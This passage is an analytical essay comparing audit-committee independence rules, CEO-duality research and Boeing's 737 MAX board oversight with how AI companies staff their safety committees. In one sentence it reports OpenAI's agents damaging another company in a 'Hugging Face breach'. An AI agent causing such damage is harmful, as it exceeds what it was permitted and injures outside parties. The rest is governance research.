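Many of the figures the audit committee questions are estimates. Suppose customers owe the invented software company $300 million at the end of the year. The chief executive expects 2 per cent of that to go unpaid, and the auditor expects 12 per cent. Ignoring tax, the company made a profit of $60 million on the chief executive's estimate and $30 million on the auditor's. Neither has lied, and nobody will know who was right until the customers pay or default.

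A chief executive on the audit committee would help settle this dispute after proposing one of the two answers, and his bonus might depend on the result. He could also help decide whether to keep an auditor who disagreed with him. His position would be much the same as when he judged the safety of his own Monday release, except that the figure in question would be the rate of unpaid bills instead of the rate of deleted records.

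Klein (2000), in *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*, describes the audit committee as an arbiter between managers and auditors, who can disagree in good faith about how to apply accounting rules. She expects independent directors to arbitrate best because they do not depend on management for money and can resist pressure to change the figures.

### No fees, no ties and control of the auditor

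American stock exchanges began requiring or recommending independent audit committees in the 1970s, but for two decades the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) did not define independence in its rule. In December 1999 the NYSE and Nasdaq required audit committees to have at least three directors, all independent. The new definition excluded current employees, anyone who had worked for the company in the previous three years, and executives' close relatives. A board could make an exception for one member if it thought the company needed that person, but not for a current employee.

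After Enron and WorldCom went bankrupt following revelations of fraudulent accounting, Congress required audit committee members to be independent. Section 301 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* excludes chief executives from their own companies' audit committees on two grounds. Members cannot accept any consulting, advisory or other fee from the company beyond their pay as directors. They also cannot be "affiliated" with the company or its subsidiaries, which broadly rules out its executives and anyone who controls it.

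Section 301 also makes the committee responsible for appointing the outside auditor, setting the auditor's pay and overseeing the work, including any disagreement with management. The auditor reports directly to the committee. The committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense, and must give employees a way to raise concerns about the accounts anonymously.

Unlike the New York Stock Exchange's general test, the ban on fees has no minimum and covers indirect payments to members, as FindLaw's *SEC Proposes Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence and Powers* explains. If OpenAI's safety committee had to meet this standard, any payment to Gray Swan, the testing firm that Zico Kolter advised, would be barred if it counted as an indirect fee to him, whatever its size.

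The SEC, which regulates American stock markets, put section 301 into effect through rules of April 2003. These direct the exchanges not to list any company that fails to comply, according to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence*. A company can therefore be delisted for ignoring the rule, while the White House accord carries no penalty.

Anthropic's status as a controlled company exempts it from some independence rules, but not from the rule that bars executives from audit committees. Now that its shares trade publicly, Dario Amodei therefore cannot sit on its audit committee, but no exchange rule stops the board from putting him on the committee that checks its AI models.

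### How many independent members a committee needs

Researchers cannot observe a chief executive pressuring an auditor, so they look for signs of it in the company's published figures. One common measure is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's earnings and the cash from its operations. They can be proper, since a sale counts towards earnings before the customer pays, and wear on a machine reduces earnings although no cash leaves the company at the time. But accruals depend on estimates, so a manager who wants to improve the figures is likely to do it through them.

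Klein predicted each company's normal accruals from its growth in sales and the value of its property and equipment, using the pattern among other companies in the same industry that year. Averaged across industries, and leaving out a negligible term for company size, the pattern was:

normal accruals = 0.03 × growth in sales − 0.08 × property and equipment

Suppose the invented company started the year with $1 billion in assets, including $500 million of property and equipment, and its sales grew by $200 million. Its normal accruals would be $6 million minus $40 million, or −$34 million. Its operations brought in $64 million in cash. If it reports the chief executive's profit of $60 million, its actual accruals are −$4 million. That leaves $30 million of abnormal accruals, which is the amount his optimistic view of the customers added to profit. If it reports the auditor's $30 million profit,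 its accruals are −$34 million, which is normal.

He may have been right about the customers. His $30 million is 3 per cent of the company's assets, below the median abnormal accrual of about 4 per cent in Klein's sample, so it would not stand out. Abnormal accruals do not prove wrongdoing at any one company, but if they are consistently larger at companies with weaker committees, that is some evidence that the committees matter.

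Klein used 687 observations of large American companies in the S&P 500 from the early 1990s. She counted both unusually high and unusually low accruals, because managers sometimes hold back profits in a good year to report later. The percentages below are calculated from the coefficients in her draft and control for factors such as company size and debt.

| Arrangement | Share of sample | Abnormal accruals compared with other companies | Significant at the 5% level? |
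|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of audit committee independent | 86.7% | 32% smaller | Yes |
| Whole audit committee independent | 43.4% | 4% larger | No |
| Chief executive on pay committee, or no such committee | 9.2% | 52% larger | Yes |
| Chief executive on nominating committee, or no such committee | 52.1% | 26% larger | No |
| Outside holder of at least 5% of shares on audit committee | 1.7% | 61% smaller | Yes |

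By these figures, having a majority of independent members helped, but filling the last seats with independent directors made no difference. A majority can outvote everyone else, which would explain the pattern. But the result depended on the cutoff. When Klein moved it from half the committee to 40 per cent and then to 60 per cent in a simpler test, the relation was no longer significant.

The study's result for pay committees comes closest to testing the effect of a chief executive's seat. A chief executive who helps set his own bonus may tie it to earnings, which would give him a reason to inflate them. Or a board that lets him sit on the committee may be too friendly with him in other ways too. But the result was no longer statistically significant once Klein controlled for the chief executive's shareholding, which may therefore have mattered more than his place on the committee.

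The evidence for the large effect of a big outside shareholder comes from about a dozen companies. The effect may not apply to safety, because owning a large stake gives someone a reason to want accurate accounts but may also give them a reason to oppose a delay.

In the draft, the percentage of independent members on the committee had no significant relation to abnormal accruals. But Klein (2002), the published version under the same title, reports that companies with more independent audit committees had smaller abnormal accruals, as did companies with more independent boards. Companies that reduced the independence of either had large increases in abnormal accruals. This last comparison is the most persuasive because it follows the same companies over time, although a company already in trouble may also change its board.

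Even the published study had little data on executives on audit committees, because there were hardly any. The chief executive was a member at only 2 per cent of the companies in the draft, and current employees made up 1.4 per cent of all members. Klein wrote that, "for regulatory and cosmetic reasons", few chief executives took this most obvious route to influence. Nearly all the members who were not independent were affiliated directors, meaning former employees, relatives of the chief executive, or people who did business with the company. Most research on audit committees therefore compares outsiders who have ties to management with outsiders who have none. Six of the nine members of OpenAI's May 2024 committee worked for the company, which would have put it far outside the range of Klein's data.

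### When the auditor brings bad news

Whether every member has to be independent may depend on the committee's task. In *Are fully independent audit committees really necessary?*, Bronson, Carcello and colleagues (2009) studied the protection of auditors who issue going-concern reports, a more confrontational part of the job than the one Klein studied. They concluded that companies consistently got the benefits of independence only when the whole committee was independent.

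An auditor issues a going-concern report when he seriously doubts that a company can stay in business. Managers hate these reports, which can frighten lenders and customers and so bring on the failure the auditor feared. They may threaten to replace the auditor before he issues one, or replace him afterwards. Neal (1998), in *Audit committee effectiveness*, therefore proposed judging a committee by how often its company dismissed the auditor after a new going-concern report.

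Klein cites an earlier study by Carcello and Neal that found a similar pattern among 217 manufacturers in serious financial difficulty in 1994. The more executives and affiliated directors a company had on its audit committee, the less likely its auditor was to issue a going-concern report. Some auditors may have withheld the report because they expected no support from the committee.

One compromised member plausibly matters more in such a crisis than in the routine review of estimates. A majority can correct the figures over his objections, but it cannot easily stop him from telling the chief executive which director is asking awkward questions, or from arguing for a friendlier auditor. A dispute over a product launch seems closer to the crisis. If so, Altman's presence on OpenAI's committee could have mattered even with outside directors holding most of the votes.

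### Testing the rule itself

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) that Congress had ignored the research when it passed the 2002 law. She read the existing studies as suggesting that the law's governance rules, including the one on audit committees, would do little for investors. Congress, she wrote, had rushed to act before an election and had adopted old proposals that had little to do with Enron's failure. She wanted to turn the requirements into defaults that companies could drop.

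*Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), a shorter version of Romano's article, reports that no study had found any relation between an audit committee's independence and the company's performance, whether measured by profits, share prices or the productivity of its investments. That is a fair objection to anyone who promised shareholders higher returns, but a weaker one to using independent committees as a check on executives. An audit committee that stops a company from overstating its profits makes its results look worse, and a safety committee that delays a dangerous product reduces the company's sales.

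The studies of accounting failures are more relevant, but their findings conflict. Kim and Klein (2017), in *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes on Audit Committee Composition Benefit Investors?*, list several that found less fraud, fewer corrections to published accounts or less aggressive earnings management at companies with fully independent committees, and others that found no such relation. Studies that used the percentage of independent members also disagreed.

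One likely reason for the disagreement is that companies choose their own committees. An honest chief executive has little to fear from independent directors and may be happy to appoint them, so a study may credit the committee for accounts that are reliable because the executive is honest. Selection can also make independent committees look worse than they are, because a company that has just had a scandal may appoint independent directors to reassure people. OpenAI made its safety committee independent after a summer of criticism, and a researcher who compared it with quieter companies could easily and wrongly conclude that independent committees cause controversy.

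Kim and Klein avoided much of this problem by studying 1,122 companies around the time of the 1999 rule, which forced companies that did not yet comply to change. If investors expected full independence to improve a company's accounts, the shares of those companies should have risen as the rule advanced, from a speech by the head of the SEC in September 1998 to the rule's approval 15 months later. On average, those shares did not move unusually, and they did no better than the shares of companies that already complied. Kim and Klein then compared accounting quality in both groups before and after the change and again found no benefit.

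This is better evidence than a simple correlation, and it is evidence against the idea that removing the last affiliated director transforms a committee. But the companies were already required to have audit committees with at least a majority of independent members, so the study cannot show what would have happened with no independent members. It also does not test the removal of serving chief executives, since so few were members. The result fits Klein's earlier finding that most of the benefit comes with an independent majority.

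Some companies thought the strict rule would deprive them of knowledge. Two per cent of Kim and Klein's sample, including Apple and Costco, deliberately kept a member who was not independent, citing the member's experience and expertise. Felo and Solieri, in *Are all Audit Committee Financial Experts Created Equally?*, found some support for this view. Financial analysts rated a company's disclosures more highly when more of its audit committee were financial experts from firms that provided services to the company, and lower when more were experts related to its executives. A business tie may bring useful knowledge, while a family tie to the chief executive mostly brings loyalty. Section 301 bars many people of both kinds. For a safety committee, the equivalent of experts with business ties might be outside engineers who have tested the company's models for a fee.

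Requiring independent directors to do all the checking may have another drawback. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, found that companies in which most independent directors served on at least two of the three main committees overpaid their executives less, did less earnings management and were more willing to replace a chief executive who performed badly. But their boards gave weaker advice on strategy. The four directors on OpenAI's committee of September 2024 came from a small board that had other business, so the same drawback could apply to them.

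Companies can also get honest accounts by means other than independence. Carcello, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2006), in *Audit Committee Financial Expertise, Competing Corporate Governance Mechanisms, and Earnings Management*, suggest that other governance arrangements can work as well as having financial experts on the committee. Studies that isolate one feature of a committee may therefore find no effect because the company has protected itself in some other way.

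Later studies have had difficulty confirming some of the older findings. *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality*, which used data from after the 2002 law, found no significant link between going-concern reports and any of the committee characteristics it examined, in contrast to studies of the earlier period. This may count against the older studies, or it may mean that the law worked, because once every listed company has an independent committee, few bad ones are left for comparison. Cardwell, Sennetti and Poulson (2011), in *Sarbanes-Oxley and the Need for Audit Committee Independence*, questioned whether committees that looked independent under the law really supported their auditors, and reported contrary evidence from the textile industry.

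### Directors whom the chief executive helped to choose

If formally independent committees sometimes behave no better than others, the reason may be how their members were chosen. The hypothetical chief executive who suggested three of his five reviewers could influence the committee without attending a meeting. Real chief executives once had the same opportunity. At half the companies in Klein's sample, either the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or there was no such committee and the full board, including the chief executive, chose the nominees.

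Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, found that companies where the chief executive had a formal part in choosing directors appointed fewer independent directors, and more outsiders with conflicts of interest, than other companies did. The study covered 1994 to 1996, before the stock exchanges set strict rules.

When a company announces a new independent director, its share price may rise if investors expect him to watch management closely. Shivdasani and Yermack found a significantly weaker reaction when the chief executive had been involved in the choice. Investors apparently expected less oversight from these directors, even with the same formal qualifications. In a working-paper version, they added that independent directors chosen this way were more likely to sit on many other boards. A chief executive who wants light supervision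 can therefore get it by choosing a distinguished person with no spare time rather than a crony.

Share prices reflect only what investors expected. *CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements*, a 2011 study by Carcello, Neal and two colleagues, instead examined restatements, in which companies admit that accounts they have already published were wrong. Companies with independent and financially expert audit committees had fewer restatements, but only if the chief executive stayed out of the selection of directors.

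If that result is right, a rule about who may sit on the committee does little without a rule about who chooses the members. It would also help explain the mixed evidence on independence, since most studies group both kinds of independent director together. But the result is a correlation. A chief executive strong enough to choose his directors is probably strong enough to get his way with the finance staff, so the accounts might have been just as bad if someone else had chosen the directors.

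In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen counted the directors who joined a board after the chief executive took office, rather than looking at who sat on which committee. They called these directors co-opted, on the theory that they feel some loyalty to the person who was in charge when they arrived. The more co-opted directors a board had, the less likely it was to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance, and the more it paid him. Only the independent directors who had been there before him seemed to monitor him, while those who came later behaved more like insiders.

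This measure is easy to calculate, but it breaks down at companies whose founders still run them. Every director of Anthropic joined when Amodei became chief executive or later, so all of them would count as co-opted, including the four whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected. The measure uses the date of an appointment, which is a poor substitute for knowing who made the appointment. The Trust's power to choose those four directors is a better protection than their seniority could be, and probably matters more than Daniela Amodei's seat on the nominating committee.

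Formal rules now keep chief executives off the nominating committees of most listed companies, but chief executives can still have social ties to directors. In *Three Essays on Corporate Boards*, Seoyoung Kim (2009) found more earnings management at companies where the chief executive had such ties to members of the audit committee. After the 2002 law, whose Section 301 does not mention friendship, some companies had to replace affiliated members. Those that chose new members with social ties to the chief executive managed their earnings more than the rest. Kim suggests that social ties were becoming a substitute for the relationships the law had banned.

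### Safety reviewers have no restatements

All of these studies depend on outsiders eventually being able to find out that a company got its accounts wrong, and AI safety mostly lacks an equivalent. Unpaid bills come due and companies restate their accounts. Even before that, a researcher can use the published figures to estimate which companies look odd. Researchers have no such calculation for a decision to release a model. Harm is also a poor guide to how well a model was reviewed, because a carelessly reviewed model may do no harm for years and a carefully reviewed one may be involved in a disaster. The Hugging Face breach became public because OpenAI's agents damaged another company, which is a much less reliable signal than annual accounts.

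Accounts also have to meet standards that the company did not write. An auditor who objects to an estimate can cite a rule. OpenAI and Anthropic write and revise their own safety policies, so a director on a safety committee who thinks a test was inadequate may have nothing to cite except the company's policy and his own judgement.

An audit committee can do without the chief executive much more easily because it has an outside auditor. The law requires listed companies to have an auditor, whom the committee hires and who has usually seen the books of many other companies. Outside testers of AI models are in a weaker position because the company can decide how long they have for testing and, even under the accord, management can choose them. A company that copies only the part of section 301 that keeps executives off the committee may end up with independent but badly informed directors.

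The rest of section 301 would be fairly easy to copy. A safety committee could hire the outside evaluators itself, set their fee, decide what they may examine, and hear their objections without executives in the room. It could have its own budget for experts and a channel for anonymous complaints from staff. None of this requires agreed standards for AI safety. The privacy order that Facebook accepted in 2020 gave the company's committee some control over its outside assessor.

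A safety committee may also need to be stricter than an audit committee because its mistakes are harder to undo. A company that overstates its profit can publish a correction, and a court can order it to compensate shareholders. Nobody can recall a stolen model or reverse an attack it helped carry out. It is therefore reasonable to exclude a chief executive from a safety committee on weaker evidence than Romano would accept for an audit committee, provided the safety committee can still get the information the executive would have brought.

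## Chief executives who chair their own boards, and what removing them tells outsiders

Few chief executives sat on audit committees even before Congress barred them, so research on those committees can't show much about the effects of chief executives helping to oversee themselves. Far more chair their own boards, an arrangement called CEO duality. FCLTGlobal's *CEO tenure is more important than the CEO chair debate* (2026) reports that 46 per cent of S&P companies had such a chief executive at the end of 2025. Researchers have compared these companies with others for decades, and some have studied what happens when a chief executive loses the chair.

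### The case for one leader and the case for two

According to agency theory, which underlies Fama and Jensen's case for separating managers from those who monitor them, a chief executive who also chairs the board weakens it. The chair normally plans the board's meetings and influences what the directors read beforehand. *Corporate Governance and Firms Financial Performance in the United Kingdom* (2020) describes the fear that a chief executive in that position will send the other directors only the information that suits him. The directors also have to judge his work, which is awkward in a meeting he runs.

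Supporters of stewardship theory think managers generally want to do their jobs well and that divided leadership hinders them. If one person leads both the company and the board, everyone knows who decides, and the company can settle on a strategy and carry it out.

Both could be right about the invented company whose software deleted customer records. A chief executive who chaired the board could cancel Monday's release in an afternoon, with little risk of contradiction. He could just as easily leave the failed trials off the next board meeting's agenda.

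Early studies disagreed on whether companies do better when the chief executive also chairs the board. Rechner and Dalton examined 141 American companies between 1978 and 1983, and those that separated the two roles consistently did better, according to *Corporate Governance and Firms Financial Performance in the United Kingdom*. A study of 313 Australian companies had similar results. But Cannella and Lubatkin found in 1993 that companies with one person in both roles tended to earn a higher return on equity, which is profit as a share of shareholders' money.

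### Thirty-one studies and no clear effect

Dalton, Daily and colleagues (1998), in *Meta-analytic reviews of board composition, leadership structure, and financial performance*, pooled 31 studies of board leadership (69 samples, 12,915 observations) and found little evidence that a company's financial performance is systematically related to whether its chief executive also chairs the board. They also found little evidence that performance is systematically related to the make-up of the board, in 54 studies with 40,160 observations.

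A pool of that size should reveal quite small effects. If all 12,915 observations came from one uniform sample, a correlation of about 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1, would be distinguishable from chance, though it would explain only 0.04 per cent of the variation in companies' performance. The samples were not uniform, so the real margin of error is wider, but the researchers would probably have noticed a large effect that worked the same way everywhere.

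More than a decade later, *Integration of Micro and Macro Studies in Governance Research* (2010) still found "virtually no evidence" of a link between leadership structure and financial performance. Krause, Semadeni and Cannella (2014), in *CEO Duality*, reviewed the known causes and consequences of the arrangement and concluded that much remained unexplained. *CEO duality and firm performance* (2023), a review of 314 studies, traced the conflicting results to differences in how researchers measured performance, chose samples and designed studies. The studies also differed in how they dealt with endogeneity, including the problem that companies choose their own leadership structure.

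The average effect of splitting the jobs of chief executive and chair can be near zero even when the effects at individual companies are large. Suppose 100 companies split the jobs. At 50 of them, a domineering chief executive had been ignoring good advice, and the split raises annual shareholder returns by 4 percentage points. At the other 50, a capable chief executive now has to clear every plan with a part-time chair, and returns fall by 4 points. The average effect across the 100 companies is zero.

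The way boards choose could hide an effect too. If every board picked the structure that suited its company, companies with one leader and companies with two might perform equally well, even though each would do worse with the other structure. But this explanation needs boards that choose well. Krause and Semadeni (2013), in *Do Boards Think and Act Like Organization Theorists?*, tested a model of when companies should combine the jobs, and found that boards in the S&P 500 did the exact opposite of what it prescribed. (The model may of course be wrong.)

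A "separate" chair is sometimes the company's former chief executive. *Successor CEOs* (Nili, 2019) documents many cases in which the chief executive hands over that job and stays on as chair. In the sample studied in *When the Former CEO Stays on as Board Chair* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2012), 39 per cent of former chief executives remained chair for at least a year and 26 per cent for at least three. A simple count of separate chairs groups them with outsiders, though a former chief executive may be protecting his own strategy.

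### Takeovers, injuries and fraud

Profit is a poor stand-in for safety, and a company's yearly results combine thousands of decisions, most of which never reach the board. A takeover is a better comparison for a disputed product release, because it is a single large decision that the chief executive usually favours. Wang (2022), in *CEO Power and Acquisition Performance*, combined 85 studies and found that companies whose chief executive also chaired the board had worse results from their acquisitions.

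The most direct evidence on physical safety favours chief executives who chair their own boards. *Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?* (2021) used 31,924 yearly records covering individual workplaces from 2002 to 2011. Where the chief executive also chaired the board, workplaces had 1.75 fewer injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time employees, according to Safety+Health's *Powerful CEOs seem to be better positioned to foster safe workplaces*. The researchers reasoned that chief executives benefit personally from low injury rates, and that powerful ones are better at getting employees to take safety seriously. Companies led by their founders had more injuries, and this result fits Altman and Amodei, who co-founded their companies and don't chair the boards.

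These figures cover only recorded injuries, so powerful chief executives who want a low number may get fewer reports as well as fewer accidents. They also have good reasons to prevent staff injuries, because injuries interrupt work. A flawed AI model, by contrast, may mostly harm people outside the company, and preventing that harm may mean giving up sales.

Independent boards also seem to help. Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang studied a 2003 rule that required listed companies to fill at least half their board seats with independent directors. At companies that had to change, workplace injuries fell by 9 per cent and the likelihood of breaking federal workplace safety standards fell by 17 per cent, Legal Dive reported. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the study of duality provides, because the companies did not choose when to change. The two results are compatible, since a board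 can have an independent majority and still let the chief executive chair it.

Other evidence is less favourable to powerful chief executives. *CEO power and corporate social responsibility* (Harper and Sun, 2019) followed 1,574 American companies over 23 years and found that those with more powerful chief executives did less for employees, communities and other groups besides shareholders. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (2021) reviewed ten major accidents and said that poor corporate governance appeared to contribute to poor safety, but that nobody had yet shown that good governance led to good safety.

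Chairing the board may magnify the effects of a chief executive's traits. *Does overconfident CEO lead to corporate environmental misconducts?*, a study of Chinese companies, argues that the dual role gives him more freedom to act on his own preferences. It cites research that found less reporting fraud at companies led by people with a military background, with a greater difference when the same person chaired the board. RAND's *The Role of Leadership and Governance in Occupational Safety and Health* associates overconfidence and a focus on short-term results with more injuries. Fewer people could restrain a chief executive with those traits if he also chaired the board, but a cautious one could use the same power to make everyone else act cautiously.

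### Losing the chair but keeping the job

Krause and Semadeni (2013), in *Apprentice, Departure, and Demotion*, asked whether the way a company splits the two jobs matters. They studied 309 companies that did so between 2002 and 2006, and measured performance by share returns and analysts' ratings. *CEO and chair roles shouldn't be split unless completely necessary, study finds* (2012), a summary from their university, describes three kinds of split:

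| Kind of split | Chief executive | Chair | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice | New | The previous chief executive | No change |
| Departure | New | New | Performance could go either way |
| Demotion | The same | New | A large reversal of the previous year's performance |

After a demotion, the previous year's performance reversed by 150 per cent. One way to read this is that a company 10 points below its peers would gain 15 points and end up 5 above them, while a company 10 points above would end up 5 below. Krause and Semadeni therefore recommended demotion for companies in trouble that want to keep a valuable chief executive, and gave Chesapeake Energy as an example. They advised successful companies not to separate the two jobs.

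Some reversal would have happened anyway, because companies often do better after an unusually bad year and worse after an unusually good one. That alone does not explain why the reversal was larger after demotions than after the other two kinds of split, but boards don't demote chief executives at random. *Last dance or second chance?* (Krause and Semadeni, 2014) linked the kind of split to the company's earlier performance, the board's independence and how much of the chief executive's career remained. A board that takes the chair from a successful chief executive may also know about trouble that investors haven't seen yet, in which case the bad year that follows would have come even without the split.

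Demotion is the closest of the three to removal from a safety committee, since the chief executive keeps his job but loses a formal role in overseeing it. Boeing's board removed its chief executive as chair in 2019, while Altman gave up a much smaller role when he left OpenAI's committee. A new chair takes over the whole board's agenda, whereas a chief executive who leaves a committee may still vote on, or even chair, the board it advises.

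Demotion is also a public rebuke. Krause called it "an unambiguous signal to the CEO that the firm needs to be fixed". A chief executive can leave a safety committee without any such signal, as Altman did.

The dependence on earlier performance is harder to apply to safety committees, because a board can look up last year's returns but has no comparable measure for its safety reviews. If the same pattern held, removing the chief executive from the committee would help most where those reviews had been failing. It could do harm where he had been the committee's best-informed or most cautious member.

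### Share prices rose for pay plans that nobody used

A company might also remove its chief executive from a committee mainly to reassure people. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, tested whether investors reward a reform that a company adopts but doesn't carry out. They studied long-term incentive plans, which pay executives only if the company meets performance targets over several years. Shareholders like these plans because they give executives a reason to care about lasting profits. Among 408 American companies, Westphal and Zajac counted 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991, and the companies made no awards under 102 of them.

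They measured how much more each company's shares rose than the movement of similar shares would have predicted, over the two days ending when the company mailed the announcement to shareholders:

| New incentive plans | Number | Extra two-day return |
|---|---|---|
| Used | 95 | 1.85% |
| Never used | 102 | 2.13% |
| Never used, but explained as serving shareholders' interests | 53 | 2.83% |
| Never used, and without that explanation | 49 | 1.37% |

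For a company worth $10 billion, a rise of 2.13 per cent is $213 million. The small gap between used and unused plans disappeared once Westphal and Zajac controlled for other differences between the companies. Investors apparently rewarded the announcement and the explanation, whether or not companies used the plans. The gains lasted through the following year.

Companies usually announced a plan and its first awards in the same document, and every company that made awards did so when it adopted the plan. Investors who knew this pattern and saw no awards could have suspected that none would follow. Pension funds and other large investors did not seem to do better than other shareholders, since companies with many such investors had the same kind of rise after adopting plans they never used.

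The unused plans also seem to have protected chief executives from stronger oversight. Westphal and Zajac estimate that a company that had adopted one in the past three years had about 56 per cent lower odds of splitting the jobs of chair and chief executive in a given year. A 5 per cent chance of a split, for example, would fall to a little over 2 per cent. But a chief executive with enough power to prevent a pay plan from being used may also have had enough power to remain chair. Westphal and Zajac tried to account for this by controlling for signs of his power, such as the share of directors who had joined the board after him.

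This evidence concerns pay plans from the 1980s. A chief executive who leaves a committee has actually left it, and Westphal and Zajac thought that changes to a board's structure were harder to fake. But the committee's power, or the independence of its remaining members, can still exist only on paper.

In 2016 members of Congress questioned John Stumpf, chairman and chief executive of Wells Fargo, after the bank's employees had opened accounts without customers' permission. *PEFT-U* (2024), a machine-learning paper, reproduces a transcript in which a congressman asked whether one person should hold both jobs. Stumpf replied, "I am not a member of any standing committee of that board." He added that the 14 outside directors met without him and passed the New York Stock Exchange's independence test. The board may have been as independent as he described, but employees had still been opening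 such accounts for years.

### What a chief executive's absence tells an outsider

A calculation shows how much an outsider can learn from a list of committee members. Suppose that 100 of 200 companies have real safety oversight, meaning that their committees get honest information and can act on it. Of these 100, 95 keep the chief executive off the committee and five include him, perhaps for his knowledge. Of the 100 companies without real oversight, 60 keep him off because it looks better, and the other 40 include him.

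chance of real oversight if he is absent = 95 ÷ (95 + 60) ≈ 61%

chance of real oversight if he is present = 5 ÷ (5 + 40) ≈ 11%

Before looking at the list, the outsider would have put the chance that the company has real oversight at 50 per cent. If the chief executive is not on the list, that chance rises by only 11 points, because most companies with or without real oversight keep him off. If he is on it, the chance falls by 39 points, because companies without real oversight are eight times as likely to include him.

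These results depend heavily on how cheap it is for a company without real oversight to remove him. Say that looking independent is worth $18 million to such a company, because it reassures investors and regulators. Removal also has a cost, since the chief executive loses influence and may have to delay products. That cost varies evenly between companies, from nothing up to some maximum, and a company removes him if the cost is below $18 million. With a maximum of $30 million, 18 ÷ 30, or 60 per cent, of these companies remove him, as in the example above. Other maximums give very different answers:

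| Highest cost of removal | Companies without real oversight that remove him | Chance of real oversight if he is absent | Chance of real oversight if he is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 million | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| $60 million | 30% | 76% | 7% |
| $30 million | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| $20 million | 90% | 51% | 33% |

Removing a chief executive from the committee takes little power from him if he can still influence it in other ways, but a lot if the committee has its own experts and can stop a release he wants.

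A bigger reward also weakens the signal. If looking independent became worth $27 million and the highest cost stayed at $30 million, 90 per cent of the companies without real oversight would remove the chief executive, and outsiders would again learn almost nothing from his absence. The investors in Westphal and Zajac's study created this problem for themselves by rewarding unused plans as generously as used ones. A legal requirement has a similar effect. Every listed American company that follows the law keeps its chief executive off the audit committee, so outsiders cannot use his absence to distinguish good companies from bad ones, even if the rule improves them all.

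When a chief executive leaves a committee, outsiders should also take into account that he was on it. In the first example, only five of the 45 companies with the chief executive on the committee had real oversight. Suppose that public criticism then leads four of those five, and 20 of the other 40, to remove him. Only four of these 24 companies, or about 17 per cent, have real oversight, compared with 61 per cent of the companies that had kept him off from the start.

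This assumes that the removal changes nothing else. If it leads to real oversight at eight of the 20 weaker companies, perhaps because staff speak more freely or the committee gains new powers, the chance rises to 12 in 24, or 50 per cent. OpenAI gave its committee the power to delay releases in the same announcement that left Altman off the list of members. A company that only wanted to look independent would have had more reason to withhold that power than to keep its chief executive on the committee.

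## Boeing: a safety committee without the chief executive

Dennis Muilenburg was chair and chief executive of Boeing when two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Within about a year of the first crash, the board set up a safety committee without him and replaced him as chair. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight.

### What the directors heard from Muilenburg

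In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS forced the nose down because it relied on a single faulty sensor. Boeing's shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), a ruling by a Delaware judge, gives a detailed account of what the board knew. Because the directors had asked the court to dismiss the case, Zurn had to treat the shareholders' specific allegations as true. The case later settled, so the allegations were never tested at trial. But the shareholders had obtained more than 44,000 documents from Boeing to support their claims, and Zurn found that even the directors' own exhibits supported the allegations.

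By this account, the board had five standing committees and none was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general, but in practice mostly financial risk. When the board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011, the directors asked about engine options, the schedule and penalties in customers' contracts. According to three people who were there, nobody asked whether fitting larger engines to an old design would affect safety.

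Boeing had a management committee for safety, the Safety Review Board, but it operated below the most senior executives and had no way to report to the directors. In the summer of 2018 a manager at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, warned his superiors about safety there and said he had seen the military shut down operations for less. "The military isn't a profit making organization," one of them replied. The directors never heard about the warning. Muilenburg's absence from the committee did not help the directors, because the committee's information stopped several levels below them.

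After the first crash, the directors depended on Muilenburg for information. He waited a week to contact them, and his half-page email said that Boeing believed the aircraft was safe but did not mention MCAS. Two days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, issued an emergency order about an "unsafe condition". When The Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about MCAS, Muilenburg told the directors that the report was "categorically false" and blamed the crew.

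The directors first discussed the crash together on 23 November, in a call that Muilenburg described as optional. His talking points explained MCAS and a planned software change, so the directors had some information. At their two-day meeting in December, they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February, 13 days before the second crash, they decided to put off any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished.

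Muilenburg was both chairman and chief executive, which probably made this worse. In March 2019 a director, Arthur Collins, proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality and safety, and left the decision to Muilenburg and David Calhoun, who led the outside directors. But the outside directors had also seen the newspaper coverage, and Zurn found no sign that any of them had pressed Muilenburg for more information. A separate chair might have put safety on the agenda earlier, or might have been as easily reassured as the other directors.

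### The legal duty to try

Delaware law protects directors who rely on officers in good faith, but it also gives directors a duty of oversight. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them of the company's most serious risks, and then monitor it. They can be liable if they make no such effort or knowingly ignore what they learn.

The leading case on product safety concerns Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in its products killed three people. Its managers had received ten positive tests for listeria the year before. According to the shareholders' complaint, the directors heard about none of these tests, though they did hear that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

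In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019), then Delaware's chief justice, allowed the shareholders' claim to proceed. The directors had argued that the government inspected Blue Bell and that managers regularly told them about operations. Strine replied that managers at any company probably mention some operational matter at every board meeting. Complying with food regulations showed what the managers were doing, but the directors still needed their own oversight system.

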